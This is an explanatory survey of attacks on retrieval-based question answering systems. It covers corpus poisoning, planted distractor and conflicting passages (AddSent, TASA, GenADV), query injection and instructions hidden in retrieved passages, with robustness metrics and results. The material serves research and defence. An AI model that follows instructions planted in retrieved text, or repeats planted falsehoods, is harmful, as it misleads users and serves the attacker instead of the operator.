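# Adversarial robustness of open-domain question answering systems that retrieve passages

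## How does an open-domain question answering system work, and where can its text be tampered with?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a question by searching a large collection of documents. In reading comprehension, by contrast, the system receives a passage along with the question and only has to find the answer in it. Chatbots that look something up before replying do open-domain question answering, as do search engines that answer a typed question in one line.

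Most systems work in two stages. A retriever ranks the passages in a collection by relevance to the question and returns the best k (the top-k). A reader then receives only the question and those passages, and produces an answer. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) describe this design as a simplification of earlier systems, which often had many components, and attribute it to better reading comprehension models. When the reader writes its answer freely instead of copying it from a passage, the design is now usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

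Adversarial robustness is the extent to which such a system keeps answering correctly when someone has deliberately changed the text it works on. The attacker does not need to modify either model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that changing the outside material a system retrieves can be enough to steer its answer.

### From the collection to the top-k

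*Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses the example question "Where was Barack Obama born?", to which the correct answer is Honolulu, Hawaii. In academic work, the collection searched is usually English Wikipedia as it stood on 20 December 2018. Karpukhin and colleagues removed tables and infoboxes, split each article into 100-word blocks and put the article's title before each block, which produced 21,015,324 passages. Passages that contain the correct answer are called answer-bearing passages. They can come from articles other than the one on Obama, since Weller and colleagues note that the page on his mother, Ann Dunham, also leads to the right answer.

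The older way to find such passages is to match words. The usual formula, BM25, scores a passage p for a question q by adding up a contribution from each word t of the question:

$$\text{score}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}\right)}$$

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, ℓ is the passage's length and ℓ̄ is the average length in the collection. The weight idf(t) is larger for words that few passages contain, so "Obama" counts for a lot and "was" for almost nothing. b controls how much the formula penalizes long passages, and k₁ controls how quickly the benefit of repeating a word levels off. With k₁ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one mention of "Obama" adds 45% of the most the word can contribute to the score, two mentions add 63% and ten add 89%. An attacker therefore cannot push a passage up the ranking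 indefinitely by repeating a name.

Word matching fails when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the case of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage has the word "villain". Dense retrieval deals with this by comparing vectors. One neural network turns the question into a list of 768 numbers, a second network does the same for each passage, and the score is the dot product of the two lists:

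$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system computes them once in advance and only has to search for the closest ones when a question arrives. Training adjusts the two networks until a question scores higher with its own answer-bearing passage than with the passages of other questions. When training also included, for each question, one passage that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer, the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages rose from 55.8% to 65.8%. Such passages, which are close to the question in topic but do not answer it, are called distractor passages.

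Dense retrievers remain standard. *PIDP-Attack* (2026), for example, treats an embedding-based retriever (one that compares vectors) as the ordinary case. Neither scoring method checks whether a passage is true. A passage that gives Boston as Obama's birthplace can rank as high as one that gives Honolulu, because both match the question about equally well.

### How the reader combines passages

The reader produces one answer from k passages, and how it does so affects how much damage a single false passage can do. The reader that Karpukhin and colleagues built scored the passages, picked the best one and copied a span of words from it, so the answer came from a single passage.

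The original RAG model, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), uses all the passages but reads each one singly. For every passage z, the reader computes how probable an answer y is, given the question x and that passage alone. The model then adds up these probabilities, weighting each by the retriever's probability for the passage:

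$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

This summing over passages is known as marginalising, and it can let an attacker's one false passage outweigh two true ones. Suppose the retriever gives a false passage naming Boston a weight of 0.6 and two true passages naming Honolulu a weight of 0.2 each, and the reader gives each passage's answer a probability of 0.9. Boston then scores 0.54 and Honolulu 0.36. Boston wins because the retriever gave its passage more weight than the other two combined, and the reader never compares the three. A variant of the model repeats the sum for each token (a word or piece of a word), so different parts of an answer can come from different passages.

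Fusion-in-Decoder, from *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020), encodes each passage separately, together with its title and the question. A decoder then writes the answer while attending to all the encoded passages at once. Computing time grows linearly with the number of passages, rather than quadratically as it would if they were encoded together, which let Izacard and Grave use 100 passages per question. Going from 10 passages to 100 improved results by 3.5% on one benchmark and 6% on another. The encoder ignores each passage's position, so the order of the passages does not affect the answer, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) notes. A false passage among the 100 therefore has the same effect whatever its rank.

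Most current systems simply paste the question and all the retrieved passages into the prompt of a general language model that has not been trained specifically for the task. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes this as the standard pipeline, and *PIDP-Attack* adds that a fixed template combines the parts. The model processes the passages together and can in principle detect contradictions between them. But the same prompt also contains the operator's instructions, so an attacker can put an instruction into a passage instead of a false fact. *PIDP-Attack* lists a tendency to follow such instructions among the conditions that favour its attack.

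A reader also has parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and can state without any passage. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer, their model still answered 11.8% of questions correctly, whereas a reader that can only copy from passages would have answered none. This knowledge complicates every experiment on false passages, because a correct answer may come from training rather than from the text.

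### Datasets and basic measures

Much of the research uses two question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. *Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), consists of real, anonymised Google queries. Annotators were shown a Wikipedia page from the top search results for each query and marked the answer if the page contained one. The open-domain version leaves out the page and keeps only questions with answers of at most five tokens. *TriviaQA*, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), has 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, with supporting documents that the researchers gathered separately. Both sets lean towards well-known people and places, and Wikipedia articles often repeat facts about them. Weller and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to subjects that appear in only a few articles.

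Recall at k, which Karpukhin and colleagues call top-k accuracy, measures the retriever by the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains an accepted answer. On Natural Questions, their dense retriever reached 78.4% at k = 20, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%, probably because the annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and reused its words. Recall rises with k. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) reports 48.5% with one passage, 72.9% with five and 88.7% with 100. A passage only has to contain the answer string to count as a success, so one about Honolulu's airport would count for the Obama question.

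Exact match measures the whole system as the share of answers identical to an accepted answer after normalisation (lowercasing and removing articles, punctuation and extra spaces). If the only accepted answer is "Honolulu", then "Honolulu, Hawaii" counts as wrong. On Natural Questions, the 2020 systems scored 41.5 (the copying reader of Karpukhin and colleagues), 44.5 (the original RAG model) and 51.4 (Fusion-in-Decoder). All three were trained on short answers. A language model that replies in a full sentence would score zero even when it was right, so these figures are a poor benchmark for present systems. Attack research often reports the attack success rate instead, which *PoisonedRAG* (2024) defines as the fraction of target questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer. This rate excludes other wrong answers, although they also mislead the user.

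### What an attacker may change, know and want

An attacker might change the question. In *PIDP-Attack*, the attacker appends text to a user's question on its way to the system and also adds passages to the collection. The attack depends on the system treating the question as trustworthy.

More often the attacker changes the collection. Weller and colleagues model attackers who alter existing pages, as anyone can on Wikipedia. Other studies allow attackers only to add documents. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) regards an attacker who can insert documents but not read or delete any as the realistic case. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) lists wikis, web crawls and user uploads as the settings that make insertion possible. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues examined, 42 describe attacks mainly on the collection before retrieval, and only 5 describe attacks mainly on the question,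 the ranking or the retriever. Most of the others cover the extraction of private data, a separate problem.

Studies usually assume that the attacker can add text to the collection. *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows its attacker one new document per question and does not establish whether any particular deployment would allow even that. The success rate in such a study measures how often an attack works once the document is in the collection, not how likely a real attacker is to get it there.

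Attackers also differ in what they know. Most studies assume they know the question in advance and can write a passage to fit it. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker knows neither the questions nor their topics and has to prepare one document using generated questions in place of the real ones. An attacker with white-box access to the retriever has its parameters and can calculate which change of wording would raise a passage's score. White-box access to the reader gives the attacker the probability of each token the reader generates. *GuardRAG* assumes the attacker knows the retriever's parameters but not the reader's.

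Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different levels of knowledge and access. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, the attacker can query the retriever and see what it returns. In *TriShieldRAG*, the attacker knows the target question but nothing about either model. *ToxicRAG* does not use the target reader's outputs while building its document, but does test the document on a substitute model. The shared label alone does not make these studies' success rates comparable.

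An attacker may accept any wrong answer, want a particular one, or want the system to give no answer. In *GuardRAG* and *ToxicRAG*, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, as would someone spreading a specific falsehood about Obama's birthplace. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) cites work in which a single document was enough to make a system reliably refuse targeted questions. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) aims to degrade answers without causing a refusal, which is harder to notice.

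A planted passage is a new passage that an attacker has added to the collection. Whatever the attacker's aim, the passage must reach the top-k and then influence the reader's answer. The number of planted passages an attacker needs depends on both steps.

### Two distinctions between edits

The first distinction is whether an edit changes the answer a passage supports. Suppose a passage contains the sentence "Obama was born in Honolulu". If an attacker rewrites "was born" as "came into the world", or adds a sentence about someone else's birthplace, the passage still supports the answer Honolulu. A system that then answers something else has clearly made a mistake.

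Entity substitution replaces a name, date, place or number in a passage with another, usually of the same type, such as "Honolulu" with "Boston". This produces a conflicting passage, which gives a different answer from the correct one. A reader that answers "Boston" has interpreted the altered passage correctly but given a false answer. If it still answers "Honolulu", it has relied on another passage or on parametric knowledge. An exact match score against the true answer doesn't distinguish answers taken from the altered text from other wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues count the original and substituted answers separately.

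They also tested edits that fall between these cases. In a passage on the year the Buffalo Bills (an American football team) last won their division, they changed "won" to "did not win" or "might win". The edited passage still contains the year but no longer supports it as the answer, and no new answer replaces it. Recall at k would still count this passage as containing the answer.

Attacks also differ in when the text is altered. Chen and colleagues made all their edits after the retriever had ranked the original passages and before the reader received them. Weller and colleagues also began with the 100 passages retrieved for a question, but then altered the entire Wikipedia pages behind some of them. If a reworded question led the retriever back to one of those pages, it would therefore return altered text too. They simulated the attack separately for each question because, they argued,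 a common attacker could not alter millions of pages. In experiments like these, the altered passage keeps its place in the ranking, so they test only the reader.

*Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021) instead adds false passages to a collection of one million Wikipedia paragraphs before retrieval, so each false passage has to rank in the top-k to be retrieved. One version of the experiment adds 2,023 false passages, and another adds 19,796. A version aimed at particular questions adds 10,101.

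Whether it matters if a passage is edited before or after retrieval depends on the edit. Replacing "Honolulu" with "Boston" leaves the passage's BM25 score for the Obama question unchanged, since neither word is in the question, so an edit after retrieval is a fair substitute for one made before. A dense retriever would have to compute a new vector for the passage, which could then rank higher or lower. Rewriting "was born" removes a word that BM25 was matching, so the passage may drop out of the top-k. An experiment that edits after retrieval would miss this change in rank. It could count an attack as successful for confusing a reader that would never have received the passage, or overlook the harm when the reader loses the only passage that had the answer.

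## How must a word-substitution attack change when no passage is given?

Researchers first developed word-substitution attacks for reading comprehension, where the attacker has the exact passage the model will read and can test edits on it until one works. In open-domain question answering, the attacker usually has only the question and its correct answer, and so must write a new passage to contain the substituted words.

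### Adding a sentence to a given passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tried to mislead reading comprehension models on SQuAD without changing the correct answer. In image recognition, researchers do this with noise too faint for a person to see. The nearest equivalent for text is a paraphrase, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and in 2017 software could not paraphrase reliably. Jia and Liang therefore left the passage as it was and appended one sentence that resembled the question but was about something else.

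The AddSent attack starts from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program swaps "ABC" for "NBC" and "domestic" for "foreign", using antonyms for ordinary words and near neighbours for names and numbers. It then picks a false answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park". About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the passage. AddSent then tries each remaining sentence on the reader model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

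Jia and Liang measured the damage with F1, which gives partial credit for words that the reader's answer shares with the accepted one. Across sixteen published readers, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of the failures they analysed, the reader had copied its answer from the added sentence. People's F1 fell only from 92.6 to 79.5, and most of that drop came from ordinary mistakes, because AddSent uses the worst result from up to five sentences. With one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2, while the four readers studied most closely averaged about 43.

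The attack worked because these readers favoured sentences that resembled the question and gave too little weight to what those sentences were about. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) analysed 100 AddSent examples with a different reader and found that the attack failed when the added sentence lacked a word from the question that had strongly influenced the reader. A successful distracting sentence has to keep those words and change others.

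A second method, AddAny, searches for a string of ten words, not necessarily grammatical, that lowers the reader's score. The search requires many queries and access to the reader's probabilities. Average F1 on the four readers fell to 6.7, but the strings worked poorly on readers they had not been tuned for. Strings tuned to one reader cut its F1 to 7.6 and left the other three between 54 and 61. AddSent's grammatical sentences transferred much better between readers, which matters to an attacker who cannot query the target.

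Training one reader on the attack helped much less once the attack was changed. The reader's F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after training on similar examples, but it was only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers. The reader had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers.

### Editing the answer sentence as well

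The Twin Answer Sentences Attack (*TASA*) combines an added sentence with synonym substitution. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) first tested which words a reader model depends on. They removed words shared with the question from the sentence containing the correct answer, but left the answer itself in place. BERT, a pretrained language model they had trained on SQuAD, scored 80.9 on exact match with the original text. Its score fell by 18.6 points when they removed the shared nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words, but by only 5.4 when they removed the shared names.

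They also tried the reverse, keeping only the shared content words and the answer, which left a fragment that a person would struggle to read. BERT's score fell by only 5.3 points. It rose by 4.1 points when they shuffled the words, but that figure overstates the effect because it is the best result among several random orders. A reader model whose score barely drops when names are removed can accept a sentence about the wrong person, provided the other words match.

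TASA uses this weakness in two ways. It makes the true answer sentence look less like the question, and it adds a false lead that looks more like it. The attack first replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, so that it can edit each sentence separately. It then collects the keywords, meaning the content words that the answer sentence shares with the question, and scores each keyword x by hiding it from the reader:

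$$I(x)=p(a\mid c,q)-p(a\mid \text{mask}(c,x),q)$$

Here c is the passage, q is the question and a is the correct answer. Suppose the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 with the full passage and 0.55 when "investigated" is masked. That word's importance score is the difference, 0.35. Cao and colleagues call their attack black-box because it never uses the reader's parameters, but it needs these probabilities.

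TASA replaces keywords with synonyms, such as "looked into" for "investigated", starting with the most important keyword. Each keyword can have several synonyms, so the number of possible sentences grows quickly. To limit this, TASA uses a beam search, which keeps only the five versions that lower the probability of the correct answer most after each substitution and continues from those. A filter then removes versions that are disfluent or have drifted from the original meaning, and any that, according to a separate model, make the question unanswerable.

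TASA builds the false lead from a copy of the answer sentence. It keeps the keywords, replaces the other names and nouns with ones of the same type, and swaps the real answer for a false one. It again uses beam search to choose among the results, then adds the best version to the end of the passage.

The table gives the exact match scores that Cao and colleagues reported for BERT and SpanBERT, a larger model. Each question came with its own text in all five datasets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

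| Dataset | BERT, original | BERT, attacked | SpanBERT, original | SpanBERT, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 80.9 | 40.1 | 88.3 | 54.2 |
| HotpotQA | 56.9 | 27.0 | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| Natural Questions | 67.4 | 43.2 | 71.7 | 51.1 |
| NewsQA | 51.6 | 39.6 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.6 | 51.5 | 67.5 | 63.9 |

The original and attacked columns do not cover exactly the same questions, because TASA could not produce a usable example for every question. On NewsQA, it produced one for 2,860 of 4,212 questions.

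Both parts of TASA contributed to the attack. On SQuAD, BERT scored 59.6 when TASA only added the false lead, 54.1 when it only substituted synonyms, and 40.1 when it did both. Ordering the keywords by importance score mattered much less, since BERT's score still fell to 41.4 when they were edited in random order.

Some of the damage may come from edits that changed the correct answer. Human judges found the correct answer preserved in 79.1% of a sample of TASA's examples. The figure was 85.9% for a rival method that leaves the original text untouched, so part of TASA's shortfall from 100% probably reflects the judges' errors.

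TASA did the least harm on NewsQA and TriviaQA, where the texts are long. Cao and colleagues argue that this is because a few substitutions and one extra sentence can affect only a small share of a long text. An open-domain reader also receives a lot of text, and several of its passages may contain the answer.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, still start from a passage that the attacker already has, but they no longer restrict the edits to the answer sentence. They score every word in the passage by how much attention a model gives it and by how far the reader's output shifts when they delete it. They then replace the five highest-scoring words with substitutes that BERT proposes.

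### What goes wrong with several retrieved passages

Both terms of TASA's importance score contain the passage c, so the attacker can't calculate the score without knowing which passage the reader model will receive. In open-domain use, the retriever chooses that passage. An attacker could run the question through a similar retriever to guess which passages will be returned, but would then have to edit them in the collection. Substituting synonyms could also lower an edited passage's rank.

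Other passages may repeat the answer, which weakens any edit to a single one. The original RAG model makes this easy to calculate, because it reads each passage singly and adds up the weighted probabilities. Masking a word in one passage z changes only that passage's part of the sum. If the retriever's weights stay the same, the importance score becomes:

$$I(x)=p(z\mid q)\,\big[p(a\mid q,z)-p(a\mid q,\text{mask}(z,x))\big]$$

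Suppose five passages have a weight of 0.2 each, and three of them give Honolulu as Obama's birthplace, each with a probability of 0.9. Honolulu's weighted total is 0.54. An edit to one of them that cut its probability from 0.9 to 0.3 would probably change the answer if the reader had only that passage. Here it lowers the total to 0.42, and Honolulu still wins unless the other passages agree on a different place. Readers that process all the passages together do not follow this formula, but they too can find the answer in an unedited passage. An attacker could alter more passages, but that would be a different experiment.

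The added sentence may also contradict the other retrieved passages. AddSent's crowdworkers had only one paragraph to check it against. Suppose an attacker adds a sentence saying that Bill Clinton, an earlier president, was born in Boston. It does not contradict a passage about Obama, but a retrieved list of presidents' birthplaces would put Clinton in Hope, Arkansas, giving the reader model evidence against the added sentence. Park and Lee (2024) raise this problem in *Toward Robust RALMs* and note that sentences made by swapping names often do not fit the other documents in grammar or content.

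### How GenADV writes a distractor passage

Park and Lee designed GenADV (generative model-based adversarial attack), which needs no passage as input. It starts from a question and its correct answer and produces a distractor passage. Their example asks who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and the correct answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen.

1. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, combines the question and answer into a sentence stating that Röntgen was awarded the first Nobel Prize in Physics. A second program finds the named entities in it, and GenADV drops any sentence with fewer than two.
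2. The language model replaces the entities with similar ones. The new sentence states that Jesse Douglas was the first recipient of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize. GenADV discards the sentence if it contains the correct answer, or if its cosine similarity to the original sentence is 0.8 or higher. Cosine similarity compares the vectors that a small model computes for the two sentences, and a value near 1 means that they probably state much the same thing.
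3. The language model writes a short supporting passage for the new sentence. In the example, the passage adds that Douglas received the medal in Oslo in 1936 for his work on the Plateau problem. GenADV discards any passage that contains the correct answer.

Requiring two entities keeps most of these passages from contradicting the correct answer. The sentence about Röntgen names a person and a prize, so replacing both produces a statement about a different prize, which does not answer the original question. If the person were the only entity, replacing him would produce a conflicting passage, in which someone else won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

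AddSent also changes the subject of the sentence together with the answer. GenADV has no counterpart to TASA's synonym edits, because the attacker has no true answer sentence to weaken. The distractor can be entirely true. Douglas did receive a Fields Medal in 1936, so checking the passage's facts would not expose the attack. Park and Lee asked the language model for accurate sentences but did not filter out false ones.

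Ten people rated 100 of the passages on three-point scales without knowing that a model had written them. The passages averaged 2.83 for natural writing and 2.24 for similarity to the question's topic, where 2 meant that some of the content or words were related. They averaged 1.14 for how far a reader could infer the correct answer from them, which is close to the minimum, as intended.

### The RAD score and what it found

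An overall accuracy figure mixes questions that an added passage spoiled with questions that the system could not answer anyway. Park and Lee therefore look only at questions that the system answers correctly with its original passages. They add one passage and count how many answers stay correct. They call the result Robustness under Additional Document, or RAD:

$$\text{RAD}=100\times\frac{\text{questions still answered correctly after the addition}}{\text{questions answered correctly before it}}$$

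If a system answers 500 questions correctly and still gets 420 of them right with the extra passage, its RAD score is 84. The score leaves out any question that the extra passage turns from wrong to right, so it measures only losses.

The researchers tested the attack on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and PopQA. For each question, a dense retriever returned five Wikipedia passages, and the researchers inserted one GenADV passage at a random position among them. For comparison, they added either a random passage retrieved for another question or the passage the retriever ranked sixth. The readers were models of about 7 billion parameters from five families (Llama 2, Mistral, Orca 2, Qwen1.5 and Gemma), the largest Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models, and GPT-4o-mini.

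GenADV gave the lowest RAD score with every model on every dataset. Gemma scored 83.8 on Natural Questions, so adding one passage made it get about 16 of every 100 previously correct answers wrong. The sixth-ranked passage, which no attacker had written, also lowered the score on Natural Questions more than a random passage did for five of seven models.

Park and Lee also tested questions for which none of the five passages contained the answer. They instructed the models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases and counted that reply as correct. The models did poorly even before any attack. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini replied "unanswerable" to 44.1% of these questions and gave a wrong answer to 53.9%. Gemma replied "unanswerable" to 52.4%, but it also gave that reply to 28.6% of the questions that did have an answer in the passages.

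The table shows RAD scores on Natural Questions under this instruction. Gemma's score of 78.5 is lower than the 83.8 above because the earlier test did not invite the model to reply "unanswerable".

| Model | Answer present, GenADV passage | Answer present, random passage | Answer absent, GenADV passage | Answer absent, random passage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral (7B) | 89.3 | 94.8 | 49.3 | 74.6 |
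| Gemma (7B) | 78.5 | 90.8 | 83.2 | 94.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 91.2 | 94.9 | 68.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen1.5 (72B) | 91.5 | 96.8 | 69.4 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.9 | 97.3 | 84.6 | 92.9 |

A random passage also lowers the score, so only the gap between scores with random and distracting passages shows how much the distracting content matters. In this table, the gap is about 4 to 12 points when the answer is present and 8 to 25 when it is absent. Models seem more likely to take an answer from the distractor when they haven't found one elsewhere, though Gemma is an exception.

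The figures for unanswerable questions are based on few examples. Mistral correctly replied "unanswerable" to only 11% of the Natural Questions examples without an answer, or at most roughly 130. Park and Lee left the smaller Llama 2 model out of this test because it had recognised fewer than 30 as unanswerable.

### When the added passage gives a different answer

In a separate experiment, Park and Lee used conflicting passages. They again started from a sentence containing the correct answer, but changed only the answer, replacing it with a similar name or other entity of the same type. A language model then wrote a passage supporting the false claim, and they inserted it among the five retrieved passages. In a manual check of 100 such passages, 83 contradicted the correct answer, one did not, and 16 were unclear, so the experiment may slightly understate the effect of a real contradiction.

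On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini kept 74.8% of its correct answers. It switched to the false answer in 16.1% of cases and gave some other response in 9.0%. The largest Qwen1.5 model kept 82.6%, and Gemma kept only 57.9%. Under the same basic instruction, Gemma had kept 83.8% after a GenADV passage, so it lost far more correct answers to a direct contradiction than to a distractor.

The models rarely flagged the contradiction, even when Park and Lee instructed them to reply "conflict" if the documents gave different answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini did so for 11.5% of the conflicting examples, and Mistral, the best of the group, did so for 35.9%.

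### Would a retriever return the passage?

Park and Lee inserted every passage after retrieval, so their scores measure the effect of distractors that have already reached the reader. Their own example suggests that a retriever would never return many of these passages. The opening of the Fields Medal passage shares little with the question beyond the word "first", and BM25 would score the many Wikipedia passages about Nobel laureates in physics much higher. A dense retriever might rate the Fields Medal passage better, but Park and Lee did not test this. Replacing the names stops the passage from contradicting the answer, but it also removes the words that would help a retriever find the passage. Attacks whose passages must also be retrieved are a separate line of research.

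Retrievers return distractors that nobody planted. For the same Nobel question in Natural Questions, Park and Lee found that the retrieved passages included one about Yuval Katzenelson, an Israeli teenager who won first prize in a competition in 2012, and that a model gave his name as the answer.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, studied such passages systematically. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

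$$DE_q(p)=1-p(\text{decline}\mid q,p)$$

A passage that leaves the model with a 15% chance of declining to answer has a distracting effect of 0.85. When a dense retriever searched Wikipedia, the irrelevant passages it ranked higher had a larger effect on average. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results more carefully, increased the effect of the irrelevant passages near the top. Amiraz and colleagues argue that an irrelevant passage that fools the retriever and the reranker is also more likely to fool the reader. A better retriever may find more passages that contain the answer, while the irrelevant ones it still returns become more harmful.

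They then placed an irrelevant passage next to one containing the answer, using questions from Natural Questions. An irrelevant passage with an effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with such a passage, but only to 80.1% with one whose effect was below 0.2. These losses from strongly distracting passages are larger than an average irrelevant passage would cause, because those passages had already misled the same model when given alone.

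Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write several kinds of distractors. Passages on a related topic, the kind closest to GenADV's, were the least distracting. Of the generated kinds, passages that mentioned a wrong answer but described it as uncertain were the most distracting. These fall between a distractor and a conflicting passage, because they name a wrong answer without asserting it. GenADV may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve without making an openly false claim.

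The order of passages from most to least distracting was similar across the models in the study, which Amiraz and colleagues take as evidence that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage. The size of the effect can still vary a lot between models. One passage about a Willie Nelson song had an effect of 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B.

### Distractors and newer models

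These experiments used systems from 2024 or earlier. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tested three newer models, gpt-5-mini, gemini-3.5-flash and grok-4.3, on 270 questions about long documents. Each model received the document containing the answer, either alone or with two or four others. The extra documents were either on the same topic but without the answer, or taken from unrelated questions. Both kinds were about equally long, so any gap between the results should come from topic rather than length. A language model judged whether each answer was correct.

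| Documents supplied | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source document alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| With two on the same topic | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| With two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| With four on the same topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| With four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

For gpt-5-mini, documents on the same topic did more harm than random ones, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 points with four, or about 8 and 11 of the 270 questions. The difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the two sizes. The other models showed no consistent pattern. Gemini did slightly better with same-topic documents than with random ones when given four, and Grok did when given two.

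These losses are smaller than most of those in the earlier studies, but the tests differ too much to credit newer models with the improvement. Luo and colleagues used real documents of 10 to 40 pages that matched the source in topic, whereas Park and Lee built each passage around one specific question and answer. The 2026 figures are also changes in overall accuracy, in which newly correct answers offset lost ones, while RAD counts only the losses. Every question in *MUDDLE* came with the document that answers it, so the tests did not cover questions without that document, where distractors did the most damage to Mistral and the larger Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models.

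## What does a system answer when the correct name is replaced in some of its passages?

After an entity substitution, the reader can take its answer from the altered passage, from any passage the attacker missed, or from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. The first experiments supplied a single passage, so the answer could come only from that passage or from parametric knowledge.

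### Replacing the answer in a single passage

For *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that makes such substitutions. In one example, the question asks who the US fought in World War 1, and the passage states that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The program identifies "Germany" as a place, changes every mention of it to "Taiwan", and records "Taiwan" as the substitute answer. It skips questions whose answers are not people, dates, numbers, organisations or places.

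The program can choose the substitute in four ways:

- Same-type substitution, which Longpre and colleagues call corpus substitution, picks a random answer of the same type from the same dataset.
- Type-swap substitution picks an answer of a different type, so the passage might state that the United States declared war on 1995.
- Popularity substitution picks a name of the same type from Wikidata, a public database of facts, within a chosen range of monthly Wikipedia page views.
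- Alias substitution picks another name for the same thing, so the correct answer does not change.

The researchers graded samples and found 84% of the same-type substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages and 16% of the type swaps.

Their main reader was T5, a language model that they trained on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. For the test, they bypassed the retriever and gave the reader a passage known to contain the answer, first in its original form and then altered. They kept only the questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

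$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions for which the reader still gives the original answer after the edit, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. In one test on Natural Questions, these shares were 17% and 47%, so the ratio p_o/(p_o + p_s) was 17/64, or about 27%.

The ratio leaves out the other 36% of questions, for which the reader gave a third answer. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers and found that 19 did not come from the passage. When they changed a passage to state that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", for instance, the reader answered "the oiled bird" (the correct answer is "the crazy chicken"). Another eight were fragments or variants of the original or substitute answer that exact match had rejected. An attacker who wants any wrong answer would count most of these cases as successes, so a high memorisation ratio does not mean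 that the reader was robust to the edit.

### What made readers fall back on memory

The reader fell back mostly on answers it had seen in training. The ratio was 27.1% for development questions whose answers also appeared in the training set and 1.5% for those whose answers did not.

The ratio also grew with model size. When Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, it rose from under 15% to at least 50% for familiar answers. A reader trained on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often, also ignored the altered passage more often in the test.

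The choice of substitute also mattered. On questions close to the training data, the reader adopted popular names more readily than obscure ones. When the researchers replaced a date or number with a name, the reader gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. They suggest that readers may therefore have some accidental protection against obviously false answers, which gives an attacker a reason to choose a believable one. Even when the substitute was an alias for the correct name, the reader gave an answer that was neither the original name nor the alias in at least 15% of cases.

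A reader that can only copy words from the passage had a negligible memorisation ratio, since the original answer was no longer there to copy. At least 15% of the time, it still gave an answer that was neither the original nor the replacement.

Longpre and colleagues considered reliance on memory a fault because it stops a system from keeping up when facts change. To reduce it, they added altered passages to the training data, with the substitute marked as the correct answer. The added examples were about a quarter as numerous as the original training set. The ratio for familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. On unaltered passages, exact match rose from 32.9 to 40.0 for questions with unfamiliar answers, and from 21.4 to 25.8 on NewsQA, a dataset of news questions that the reader had not trained on.

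The same training makes attacks easier. When every passage contains the false name, a reader with a ratio near zero rarely gives the correct one. Whether that counts as an error depends on how robustness is measured.

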